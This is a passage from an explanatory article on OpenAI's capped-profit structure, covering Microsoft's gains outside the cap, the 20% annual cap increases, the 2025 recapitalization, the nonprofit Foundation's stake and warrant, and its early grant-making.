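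Even in 2022, nobody outside the deal could have worked this out, because OpenAI had not published its investors' individual caps and neither company disclosed the 2021 investment until 2023. The public learned most of the details only because journalists obtained documents and one of the founders sued.

### Gains that the cap did not cover

The cap limited what Microsoft could receive as an investor, but not what it could earn as OpenAI's supplier and business partner. OpenAI bought computing power from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, so part of Microsoft's investment came back to it as sales. Microsoft could also build OpenAI's models into its own products, and the two companies agreed to share revenue.

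Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, noted in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure than from its capped return, according to GeekWire. Wetter testified that the partnership had brought in about $9.5 billion of direct revenue by March 2025. The Information, a technology news site, counted more than $30 billion in revenue between 2023 and 2025, including Azure rentals and sales of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. These figures don't subtract Microsoft's costs. Wetter put its total spending related to OpenAI, including its investments, at more than $100 billion.

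A cap on investors' returns is a weaker limit when the biggest investor is also the biggest supplier. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for computing power came out of revenue, before there was any profit to distribute, so they did not count toward the cap. If Microsoft charged more for its servers, it earned more outside the cap, and the nonprofit had to wait longer for any profits above it. There is nothing wrong with paying a supplier, and OpenAI would have needed computing power from somebody.

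### Whether the cap was ever tight

Hood was also skeptical of the cap. In an email to Nadella and other executives on July 14, 2019, she wrote that it was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She added that the decision was Altman's.

Hood was probably comparing Microsoft's $20 billion cap with the market value of listed companies. To reach the cap, OpenAI would have had to pay Microsoft more than most listed companies are worth. In 2019, OpenAI had around 100 employees in the partnership and no commercial product. Hood had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since she was writing privately to colleagues and Microsoft stood to gain from a high cap. Her email is good evidence that a well-informed investor did not think it was giving up much.

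Altman had described an even higher threshold before the structure was public. In November 2018 he had dinner with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who later testified that he found the capped-profit idea "surprising and interesting". According to the filing by Musk's lawyers, Scott then told Nadella that returns would be "capped at $500B", and Altman's explanation was that anything over $500 billion would go to the nonprofit. (Heath's heading applies this figure to Microsoft's own investment, but the same filing puts Microsoft's cap at $20 billion, so it was more likely a total for everyone.)

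The threshold was still far off in early 2023. Buyers of employees' shares were valuing OpenAI at around $29 billion, and the company hoped for $1 billion in revenue in 2024. The capped claims of $275 billion were more than nine times the valuation and 275 times the hoped-for revenue. With the caps so far away, OpenAI's investors had almost the same financial incentives as ordinary shareholders. They stood to gain from each additional dollar of profit, including any dollar earned by releasing a dangerous system early. This weakens OpenAI's 2023 argument that the cap removed the incentive to chase value without limit.

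The height of the cap came up again when Musk testified in 2026. He said he had not objected to the 2019 and 2021 investments because their returns were capped. He considered a cap compatible with a charitable mission unless it was so high that profits were effectively unlimited (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed him on whether capped investments broke the agreement to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. "It depends on how high the cap is," Musk answered (Ortutay, 2026). He said OpenAI was "really a for-profit" with a "super high" cap.

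Musk was a rival suing for damages, and the distinction was convenient for him because it explained why he had not complained earlier. He also admitted that he had not reviewed the original proposal very closely, and he did not seem sure what Microsoft's cap was, according to The Verge's *We’re still talking about whether Musk read the term sheet*. But he was right about the height of the cap. With a cap of a quadrillion dollars, OpenAI could still have called itself a capped-profit company without limiting any investor's profit in practice.

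OpenAI answered that AGI would be worth so much that even a high cap would leave most of the value to the nonprofit. It told Kahn that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap. The "orders of magnitude" in its 2019 announcement, taken literally, would mean that AGI was worth at least a hundred times what OpenAI owed investors and employees. A hundred times $275 billion is $27.5 trillion, roughly the annual output of the American economy.

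At least one economist's models give numbers on that scale. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia estimated that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom thezvi quotes, calculated that Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share would make the company worth $30.9 trillion. If OpenAI distributed that much under the 2023 caps, before any increases, investors and employees would get less than 1% and the nonprofit more than 99%. Lovely's estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, as the width of Korinek's range suggests, but the cap would still have mattered a great deal if the company were worth a tenth as much.

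Hood and OpenAI could both be right, because they had different outcomes in mind. Hood was judging the cap by the returns Microsoft could reasonably plan for, almost none of which exceeded it. OpenAI was describing what would happen if it achieved its goal. The cap probably had to look loose to investors, or they would not have put in the money. They accepted it easily because they thought returns above it were very unlikely. If they were right, the nonprofit's claim to those returns, which was meant to benefit the public, was not worth much at the time.

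Those outcomes later became much more likely. OpenAI's value passed $500 billion in 2025, the year it removed the caps, and reached $852 billion in 2026, about three times the 2023 total. These valuations were guesses about future profits, not money OpenAI could distribute, and the yearly increases would have raised the threshold. Still, the cap was becoming a real constraint by the time OpenAI removed it.

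Another problem with OpenAI's reply is that it treats the value of AGI as the company's profit. The nonprofit's excess came from distributions, so OpenAI first had to earn that value as profit. If several companies build AGI at about the same time, competition could push prices down until customers keep most of the gains. That might be very good for the public, but OpenAI might never earn enough to pay its investors up to their caps, and the nonprofit would get no excess. The cap was best suited to a world in which one company won and made extraordinary profits. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as though a single AGI effort might dominate.

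## How the cap was loosened and then dropped

In 2021 Altman said that OpenAI's cap was in "single digits now", apparently meaning the multiple for new investors. This is consistent with the 6x cap on Microsoft's $2 billion investment of March 2021, and OpenAI had expected since 2019 that later rounds would have caps below 100x. The first investors kept their existing caps.

Neither company had disclosed the investment, so people who heard Altman's remark could not tell how much money it applied to. They also did not know how keen he was to please Microsoft. In February 2021, while the companies were still negotiating, he emailed Microsoft that he was happy to move significantly from the term sheet. He wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", according to court records that GeekWire read.

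### A cap that grew by 20% a year

The lower multiple for new investors left more for the nonprofit. But when Microsoft invested $10 billion in January 2023, OpenAI agreed to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, which left less for the nonprofit.

Microsoft's directors learned of the increase that month from a footnote in Brad Smith's memo to them. The public learned of it later in 2023 from The Information and The Economist, which mentioned it in a parenthesis as a "rule change". OpenAI had not announced the rule, and there is no sign that it publicly confirmed the reports. The clearest confirmation came in May 2026, when Nadella confirmed the memo's figures in court, as GeekWire reported.

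It is not publicly known who approved the rule for OpenAI. The nonprofit's board controlled the business, and the nonprofit was also the party that stood to lose. According to Ithildin, Reid Hoffman sat on both OpenAI's board and Microsoft's until he left OpenAI's in February 2023. His foundation was also a first-round investor. OpenAI's rules should have kept him from voting on a question like this, but there is no public record of any vote.

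About a month after signing the agreement, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which presented the cap as a limit on OpenAI's own recklessness. The post did not mention that the cap would soon start to grow.

Accounts differ on whose caps the rule raised. The Economist applied it to the 100x cap on people who had invested four years earlier. Luciano-Adams, who reported on the 2026 trial, applied it to Microsoft's whole $92 billion, including the claims from 2019 and 2021. Ithildin, citing court filings, applied it only to the $60 billion that Microsoft could receive on its 2023 investment. Schizer, Musk's expert witness, spoke more generally of increases for investors. The rule certainly covered Microsoft's 2023 investment and probably some older investments too.

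Raising the caps on older investments would be harder to defend. OpenAI could say it had to offer Microsoft better terms to get another $10 billion, but it already had the first investors' money, and they had agreed to a fixed limit. Perhaps OpenAI needed their consent to the new order of payment and offered them a rising cap in return, but nothing public shows this.

### What the increases would have done to the excess

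The increases compound because each one applies to the already raised cap. After n increases, a cap that started at m becomes m × 1.2ⁿ. A 100x cap rises to 120x, then 144x, and reaches about 249x after five increases and 619x after ten. A 6x cap would pass 100x after sixteen increases.

In the invented example from the previous section, investors had claims of $81 billion. Those claims grow to about $202 billion after five increases and $502 billion after ten. If OpenAI distributes nothing until then, the nonprofit receives the following:

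| Total distributions | No increases | After five increases | After ten increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $19 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $162 billion | $81 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $919 billion | $798 billion | $498 billion |

The nonprofit's $19 billion disappears quickly. After one increase it is less than $3 billion, and after two it is gone.

OpenAI's real threshold started at about $275 billion, according to Schizer. How fast it would have risen depends on which claims the rule covered. These figures leave out inflation:

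| Claims that rise by 20% a year | Threshold after five increases | After ten increases |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2023 investment only | $364 billion | $587 billion |
| All of Microsoft's investments | $412 billion | $753 billion |
| Every claim | $684 billion | $1.7 trillion |

The calculations so far assume that investors wait and then receive everything at once. In practice OpenAI would probably have paid them over many years, and Luciano-Adams reported that Microsoft's amount would keep rising until OpenAI had met the target. If the 20% applied to whatever OpenAI still owed, it worked like interest on a debt, and the remaining claims would grow in any year that OpenAI paid less than the increase.

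The first year's increase on $81 billion is $16.2 billion. If OpenAI distributes $10 billion a year, after ten years it has paid investors $100 billion, more than their original claims, and still owes them about $242 billion. At that rate, it will never finish paying them, and the nonprofit will never receive any excess. If OpenAI distributes $20 billion a year instead, it pays off the investors in the tenth year, after giving them about $182 billion, and any excess after that goes to the nonprofit.

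The first year's increase on the full $275 billion would have been $55 billion, while OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion. But that revenue had roughly tripled each year from $2 billion in 2023, according to GeekWire. If OpenAI had kept growing like that and become very profitable, it could have overtaken a threshold that grew by 20% a year. The rule would have cost the nonprofit most if OpenAI had grown more slowly or taken a long time to make a profit.

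There was a reasonable case for raising the cap somewhat. A capped return is worth less the longer an investor waits for it. An investor who gets back six times her money has earned about 43% a year if it takes five years, but about 9% if it takes twenty. Fortune wrote in January 2023 that it could be quite a while before Microsoft or anyone else saw a meaningful return. A fixed cap would also have given investors a reason to press for early payouts, which might have pushed OpenAI to release products sooner. A cap that grows with time reduces that pressure.

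This case does not really justify 20%. According to Luciano-Adams, Microsoft's target also rose with inflation, and the 20% came on top. An investor who is sure of being paid eventually would be delighted to wait on those terms. OpenAI's investors were not sure of being paid, but their original multiples were already supposed to compensate them for that risk. Schizer made the related point that the increases would come out of the residual profits meant for the nonprofit. (OpenAI called three experts to rebut his testimony, according to Local News Matters, a news site in the San Francisco Bay Area.)

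OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, so at most one increase can have taken effect, and the rule probably cost the nonprofit very little. But it shows that, well before abolishing the caps, OpenAI was willing to give up part of the nonprofit's claim in order to raise money.

### Investment that depended on a new structure

Altman had been thinking about a bigger change since at least February 2022, when he shared plans with Microsoft for restructuring OpenAI as it became more commercial. One objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", according to a January 2026 court order quoted by Ithildin. American charities may not operate for the private benefit of individuals, and a charity that controls a company with rich investors risks breaking that rule. Microsoft therefore knew that OpenAI was considering this change almost three years before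 OpenAI proposed it publicly.

In 2024 OpenAI needed much more money. The Financial Times, citing three unnamed people, reported that the company was considering a simpler structure. According to Zafar's account of the report, *OpenAI Considering Removing Cap On Profits For Investors*, this could mean removing the cap to attract investors.

New investors also disliked Microsoft's place in the order of payment. As OpenAI neared a new funding round, Holmes, Drew and Koehn reported in The Information that some of these investors privately hoped Microsoft would give up its right to a large share of future profits, because it lowered the value of their own stakes. Microsoft could veto any change to that right, and its executives did not want to change it as part of the round. Microsoft's contract also protected its profits if OpenAI became an ordinary for-profit company.

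OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. According to the reports summarized in Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, it promised to become a public benefit corporation within two years or repay the money with 9% interest. Investors would get ordinary equity in the new company, and the profit cap would end.

OpenAI did not consult the public about this promise, and journalists had to report the terms from unnamed sources. The promise made the existing structure much more expensive to keep. Before October 2024, the nonprofit's board could have kept the cap and lost only the chance of easier funding. Afterward, the board was still legally free to keep it, but doing so could have left a company that was losing money with a bill of more than $6.6 billion.

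On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced its plan to replace the capped structure. Its staff called the work "Project Watershed", according to GeekWire. The business would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock, and the nonprofit would own some of it but give up control. OpenAI's main reason was that investors putting in large sums wanted conventional equity.

The plan met strong opposition, including from Musk, who accused OpenAI of converting a charity into a business. In April 2025, OpenAI told the court that this was false, because the nonprofit would continue to exist and would be "one of the best-resourced in history" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI thus answered the accusation that the charity would disappear, but not the complaint that it would lose both its control of the business and its claim to profits above the cap.

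Meanwhile, more money had come to depend on the change. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to invest $30 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. It could cut its contribution to $20 billion if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company, according to a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson, republished by Advisor Perspectives. The journalist Garrison Lovely gave a larger figure for the money at stake, writing in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* that investors in the last two rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI missed its deadlines for ending the nonprofit's control. The two accounts are not fully consistent, but either sum was large compared with OpenAI's revenue.

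### The reversal that kept control but not the cap

In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI gave up part of the plan. Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, announced that the nonprofit would continue to control the business. Altman addressed the cap in a letter to employees, published by OpenAI the same day, writing that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

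He did not say outright that investors' returns would no longer be capped, so Lovely and Olson had to infer it. Olson was nearly certain, since nothing caps the value of a share in a normal company. OpenAI confirmed it to The Information, whose reporters noted that uncapped returns also made it possible again for OpenAI to go public.

OpenAI argued that the revised plan still met its commitments to investors such as SoftBank and Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm. One investor called it the "best outcome given the parameters that exist right now". According to Olson, Altman said SoftBank was willing to invest the full $30 billion even with the nonprofit in charge.

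Before the reversal, Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its fundraising, told Transformer that ending the nonprofit's control would make OpenAI considerably more valuable to investors. Yet investors seem to have accepted OpenAI's decision to keep that control and drop the cap. Perhaps they cared more about ordinary stock than about control. Or they may have thought the nonprofit would rarely use its control against them, after its board fired Altman in 2023 and then took him back within days.

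The announcement emphasized control of the company rather than who would receive its profits. The public campaign against the December plan had focused on control, so OpenAI could present its decision as a concession to critics. The critics did win something important, but OpenAI went ahead with its December proposal for distributing profits.

### Microsoft's consent

OpenAI still could not carry out the plan without Microsoft, which had not yet agreed to it in May. Wetter, the Microsoft executive, confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft's approval rights over major decisions covered turning the business into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and, in his words, "zero voting rights", but it could still influence the restructuring because it had the power to block it.

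The deadline strengthened Microsoft's position. SoftBank's financing depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025, according to GeekWire. If Microsoft had refused or kept negotiating into January, OpenAI could have lost the money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) described the negotiations as painful. The two companies signed a preliminary agreement on September 11 and gave themselves 45 days to finish the terms. OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28.

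Microsoft exchanged its capped claims for about 27% of the new company, a stake that it and OpenAI valued at roughly $135 billion in a joint statement. The caps on its old claims started at a total of $92 billion and could have risen to about $110 billion by then, if the first 20% increase applied to all of them. So Microsoft's stock was worth more on paper than the most it could have received under its caps that year. The caps would have kept rising, and the stock might fall, but the stock's value has no upper limit.

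OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Azure. Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, even if OpenAI builds AGI before then. Under the earlier terms, the board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Now an independent panel has to confirm any such declaration. In return, Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business.

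The public, which had no approval right, depended on the nonprofit's board and the two attorneys general to bargain on its behalf.

### How close the first investors were to 100x

By 2025, the first investors may have had a strong reason to want the cap removed. Olson thought OpenAI's $300 billion valuation could put some of them "within throwing distance" of a 100x return, and the available figures support her estimate.

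A court exhibit confirms the limit for one early investor. The University of Michigan put in $20 million before ChatGPT existed, and its target was $2 billion, 100 times as much. That target was the most the university could receive under the old structure, not what the stake would sell for, though The Next Web reported that the stake was now worth $2 billion.

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, calculated that Khosla Ventures and Hoffman had a paper return of 86 times their investment when OpenAI employees were preparing to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. It assumed that both had invested when OpenAI was worth $1 billion, and divided the later valuation by the earlier one. Investors' percentage of a company shrinks each time it issues new stakes to other people, and the calculation ignores this dilution.

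The same method gives 157x at the October 2024 valuation and 300x at the March 2025 valuation. Even after dilution, the first investors would have reached 100x in March 2025 if they had kept at least a third of their original percentage. OpenAI had raised a great deal of money and given large stakes to its staff, so the first investors could have kept less than that. They were probably close to the cap or past it, though nobody can be sure without the ownership records.

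Investors with lower caps might also have reached them. Sacra estimated that investors who bought in 2021 had made 4.3 times their money at the $86 billion valuation. At $300 billion, their return would be 15 times before dilution, well above a single-digit cap. But some of these investors bought existing stakes and may have taken over the sellers' higher caps.

These are paper gains, and OpenAI had not distributed any profit. The first round also accounted for only about $10 billion of the $275 billion in claims, so removing the 100x caps alone would have made little difference to the nonprofit. But given these figures, investors in 2025 probably didn't see the caps as too remote to matter.

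### Altman's reason for dropping the cap

In his May 2025 letter, Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many great AGI companies. He did not explain why the number of companies mattered to the cap.

He may have meant that competition would keep OpenAI's profits below the caps, so the nonprofit would lose little by giving up its claim to profits above them.

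Lovely took Altman to be saying something like this and thought it made little sense, because if OpenAI no longer expects enormous profits, the caps should be irrelevant and needn't be removed. Investors reportedly pushed for their removal, which suggests to him that they still saw a real chance of profits above the caps. One investor, SoftBank's head Masayoshi Son, publicly predicted in late 2024 that four companies would earn trillion-dollar profits from AI, so he expected enormous profits even with competition.

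Lovely's reply is persuasive against the claim that the excess had become worthless, but it does not prove that investors expected to reach their caps. Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion, with a 90% chance of getting back $2 billion and a 10% chance of getting back $50 billion. Her average return is $6.8 billion. A 6x cap lowers it to $2.4 billion, so she has good reason to want the cap removed, even though it will probably never affect her. The $4.4 billion difference is the average amount the nonprofit would have received, so whatever removing the cap adds to her average return comes out of the nonprofit's.

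Altman's reason is stronger as a point about raising money. If only one company had a serious chance of building AGI, investors who wanted a share would have to accept its terms. Once there are several, they can invest in a competitor that has no cap. Anthropic and xAI were raising money, and neither limited investors' returns as OpenAI did. OpenAI might then have to drop its cap to pay for the computing power it needed, however large it expected its profits to be. If it kept the cap, fell behind and never made a profit, the nonprofit would get nothing.

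This would justify removing the cap in 2025, but it does not fully explain the earlier changes. OpenAI agreed to the 20% increases in January 2023, before xAI existed and before Anthropic had released its chatbot, Claude. OpenAI had also warned in its 2018 charter that AGI development might become a competitive race, so it already knew it might have competitors. The need for money explains all the changes better than the number of competitors does, since each time OpenAI weakened the cap, it was also trying to raise much more money than before.

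The old structure was complex, as Altman also pointed out. Each investor had a separate cap and a place in the order of payment. Instead of stock, employees held units in a company that had a claim on OpenAI's profits, under the terms of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). They could not transfer the units without the company's consent or trade them on an established securities market. The agreement's first page carried a warning that the company might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash without paying them. An engineer comparing this with a competitor's offer of ordinary stock could easily prefer the stock.

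Some of this complexity had nothing to do with the cap. Many private companies restrict the sale of their shares, and employees usually have to earn them over several years, as OpenAI's did. But separate caps are a problem for a company that wants to list on an exchange. If one share can still pay its owner $1,000 and another only $50, they are not worth the same, and buyers would need to know each share's history. New investors also wanted to end Microsoft's priority, and the restructuring did so by giving everyone the same kind of stock. They could have wanted it for this reason even if they never expected to reach their own caps.

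OpenAI could have solved these problems without giving investors all the returns above the old caps. For instance, it could have issued ordinary stock to everyone and given the nonprofit a right to most of the company's value above a fixed total, such as $1 trillion. Every share would then have been identical, and the limit would have applied to the company instead of to each investor. The warrant that the nonprofit received in October 2025, alongside its 26% of the stock, is a similar right, but it pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Investors would probably have resisted a stronger right because it would have made the stock less attractive to them. Simplicity was a good reason to replace the individual caps, but it did not determine how much the nonprofit should get in exchange.

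## What the nonprofit received in 2025 and what it has given away

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its fixed claim on profits and its right to the excess. In exchange it received a warrant and 26% of the stock in OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. OpenAI describes all of these shares as the same type of traditional stock, and none has a cap.

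Ordinary stock pays in proportion to the shares held, from the first dollar. If OpenAI Group distributed $10 billion to its shareholders, the Foundation would receive $2.6 billion and Microsoft about $2.7 billion, regardless of how much the company had paid out before or which investors had already recovered their money.

The Foundation can also sell stock long before the company makes large profits. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the 2023 terms, it would have received only about 2% of profits until OpenAI had paid out roughly $275 billion. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, agreed that the stake would let the nonprofit start spending sooner.

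### How the warrant works

A warrant is a right to buy shares in the future at a price set in advance. The Foundation's warrant runs for 15 years, until about October 2040. The Foundation gets shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold by then, and it gets more shares the further the price is above the set price.

A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of 16.6% a year. OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion at the recapitalization, so with the same number of shares it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. It will almost certainly issue more shares, which raises the required value. With a fifth more shares, the company would have to be worth more than $6 trillion.

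OpenAI has not published a formula, but one common arrangement fits its description. The holder pays no cash and receives shares worth the difference between the market price and the set price:

S = N × (P − K) / P if P is above K, and otherwise zero

S is the number of shares the Foundation receives, N is the number of shares the warrant covers, P is the share price when the warrant expires, and K is the set price. In an invented example, the stock starts at $100, the set price is $1,000 and the warrant covers 100 million shares.

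| Share price at expiry | Shares received | Value of those shares |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | None | Nothing |
| $1,000 | None | Nothing |
| $1,250 | 20 million | $25 billion |
| $2,000 | 50 million | $100 billion |
| $4,000 | 75 million | $300 billion |

Under this formula, the warrant pays nothing if the stock rises ninefold and very little if it rises just over tenfold. The nonprofit would receive the "significant additional equity" OpenAI promised only if the stock rose much more than that, or if the warrant covers a very large number of shares.

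That number is the most important term OpenAI has kept private. Not For Private Gain wrote in November 2025 that its assessment of the nonprofit's stake depended largely on the economics of the warrant, which OpenAI had not fully disclosed. The timing is also a little unclear. Not For Private Gain described the condition as a tenfold increase in the share price within 15 years, whereas OpenAI's explanation refers to the price at expiration. If the stock reached twelve times its starting price in 2035 but fell to eight times by 2040, the Foundation would get nothing from the warrant under OpenAI's wording.

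Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when caution might be better for the public. Any large block of stock does this to some extent, because the Foundation gets richer as the company grows. But the warrant has a deadline and pays only for extraordinary growth, so a delay that set the company's growth back a few years could make the warrant worthless.

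### Why 26% has probably become about 23%

The Foundation owns a certain number of shares, not a guaranteed percentage of the company, so its stake is diluted like any other shareholder's when OpenAI Group issues new stock. Dilution does not necessarily make it poorer. For example, if the company is worth $500 billion and sells $100 billion of new stock at that valuation, the added cash makes it worth $600 billion. The Foundation's stake drops from 26% to 21.7% but is still worth $130 billion. However, the Foundation receives a smaller part of any later gain. If the company then doubles in value to $1.2 trillion, the Foundation's stake is worth $260 billion, whereas an undiluted 26% would be worth $312 billion, though the company might not have doubled without the new money.

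OpenAI's page on its structure lists directors who joined in July 2026 but still gives only the ownership percentages from October 2025, so the Foundation's current share has to be estimated. CBS News valued the whole company at $852 billion in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September. These figures suggest a share of about 23%, but both are approximate, and the $200 billion may include some value for the warrant.

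That estimate does not include a public offering, because OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027. If OpenAI sells new shares in the offering, the Foundation's percentage will fall again. The Foundation would still have the power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, because that power comes from special rights rather than the size of its stake.

The Foundation's stake could also shrink under OpenAI's proposal that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not clarified where its own 5% would come from. If the company issued new shares, every owner's percentage would fall by a twentieth, and the Foundation's would go from 23% to about 22%. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, its holding would fall to 18% and the other shareholders would lose nothing.

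### $167 billion on paper

At the end of 2025, the Foundation had about $140.2 billion in OpenAI stock and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to its first tax filing since the recapitalization. This made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The New York Times obtained the filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report at length.

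The nonprofit had started the year with about $14 million on hand. Comparing that figure with the value of the stock it received is somewhat misleading, because the $14 million seems to leave out the nonprofit's old claims on OpenAI's profits. Those claims had value, and the nonprofit gave them up to get the stock.

The $26.8 billion is almost certainly an estimate of the warrant's value. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, refers to warrants. A warrant that may pay nothing for 15 years can still be worth billions today because of what it might pay later.

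This estimate also gives a rough idea of how many shares the warrant covers. Black–Scholes, the standard formula for pricing such rights, depends heavily on how much the share price is likely to swing. With an interest rate of 4%, a value of $26.8 billion fits a warrant covering nearly a quarter as many shares as the company had at the time if the price swings about 40% a year, or about a tenth as many if it swings 60%. OpenAI may have used different assumptions or another method, so this is little better than a guess. But even the larger warrant would add only about 12% to the number of shares if the price rose twentyfold, and all the new shares would go to the Foundation.

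The Times wrote that the Foundation's stake had almost certainly gained value in 2026, as OpenAI raised money at higher valuations. However, EconoTimes published *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) alongside a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI, so a bad year for the company would leave less money for every program the Foundation hopes to fund.

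Even the full $167 billion is small for a promise to all of humanity. Divided equally among eight billion people, it would give each person a one-time payment of about $21.

### Turning stock into money

The Foundation needs cash to pay a scientist's salary, whatever the value of its OpenAI stock. The stock does not trade on an exchange, so to sell it the Foundation would have to find private buyers, agree on a price and comply with any restrictions on selling.

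A public listing would make it much easier for the Foundation to sell its shares. However, large shareholders usually promise not to sell for some months after a listing, and selling tens of billions of dollars of stock quickly would probably push the price down. The Foundation could also borrow against its shares or give shares directly to other charities. Dividends would provide cash without a sale, but OpenAI Group would first need profits that it did not want to reinvest.

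To raise $25 billion, the Foundation would have to sell about an eighth of a $200 billion stake, or a quarter if the share price halved first. It therefore has to weigh the chance of a higher price later against the risk of a lower one and the good it could do with the money now. Selling early would also give up some of the later growth that OpenAI presents as the main attraction of owning stock.

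The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in January 2026 that OpenAI defends the arrangement by saying the Foundation's giving can grow with the company's commercial success. Nonprofit advocates were uneasy and thought the Foundation could set a precedent for a new form of corporate philanthropy. Their concern is reasonable, because a charity that depends on one company's share price has a financial reason to avoid funding work that would hurt that company, such as a campaign for strict limits on its products.

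### A $25 billion commitment without a date

When OpenAI completed the recapitalization, it announced that the Foundation would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to health and curing diseases, and to "AI resilience", meaning practical ways to protect people and institutions from the risks of AI, much as cybersecurity protects banks and power grids from the risks of the internet.

Taylor's announcement gave no deadline and did not divide the money between the two areas. In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. That sum included early spending toward the $25 billion, along with spending on separate programs for jobs and communities. A few months later, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the Foundation's resilience program, gave the timing of the $25 billion only as "in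 the years ahead" in *Resilience in the age of AI*. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to meet the commitment, even if every dollar counted toward it.

OpenAI's nonprofit commission, an outside advisory group that included the labor leader Dolores Huerta, had already recommended that OpenAI significantly increase the resources it gave its nonprofit, according to Fortune (2026).

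In September 2026, Not For Private Gain criticized the pace of giving, noting that $1 billion was less than 1% of the Foundation's wealth, whereas American law requires private foundations to spend about 5% a year. Five percent of a $200 billion stake would be $10 billion. The rule does not apply to the Foundation, which is not legally a private foundation, but it is still a reasonable benchmark for how fast a rich charity should give.

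The slow start has an innocent explanation. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and with hardly any staff, it would probably waste much of a $10 billion budget. Its wealth is also harder to sell than a typical foundation's investments. These excuses will get weaker as it hires people and if OpenAI goes public. The delay is also harder to justify given Altman's expectation that OpenAI would have an internal system he'd call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, the Foundation is still getting organized during the years when its grants could help people prepare.

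### Who has received grants

In 2025 the Foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, nearly all of it through its People-First AI Fund. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the fund gave $40.5 million to 208 community organizations across the United States that December. The grants averaged just under $200,000, and recipients could spend the money as they saw fit.

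The Foundation's giving grew quickly in 2026, and these are its main announcements that year:

| Announced | Amount | Purpose | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | $9.5 million | Health and local journalism | US nonprofits and a children's hospital |
| April | More than $100 million | Alzheimer's research | Six research institutions |
| May | $250 million | Jobs and the sharing of economic gains | To be chosen later |
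| Around June | More than $130 million | AI resilience | Organizations not yet named |
| September | $60 million | Weather and crop-disease forecasts | Six organizations serving farmers in poorer countries |
| September | More than $125 million | Open scientific data | Universities and nonprofits |
| October | $50 million | Community services, arts and journalism | 163 nonprofits in 35 US states and Washington, D.C. |
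| October | $50 million, jointly with the Rockefeller Foundation | City public services | Cities chosen through a global open call |

These sums total roughly $775 million, including the Rockefeller Foundation's part. Some were plans rather than signed grants when the OpenAI Foundation announced them. By early December the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网. It had expected to invest that much in a year, though it had yet to pay out much of the money. It must have found cash for the payments it did make, presumably by selling some stock or with money from OpenAI Group.

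The spring health grants went mostly to organizations that already help patients. One recipient, Dollar For, helps low-income Americans get hospitals to forgive their bills, and wants to use AI to reach nine times as many. Another, Every Cure, uses AI to compare about 3,000 approved drugs with about 18,500 diseases to look for treatments doctors have overlooked.

The Alzheimer's grants pay for earlier-stage research. crypto.news reported that the six institutions would use AI to map how the disease develops and to design new drugs, which they would then test in the laboratory. They would also look for biological signs that could help doctors diagnose the disease, and for existing drugs that might treat it.

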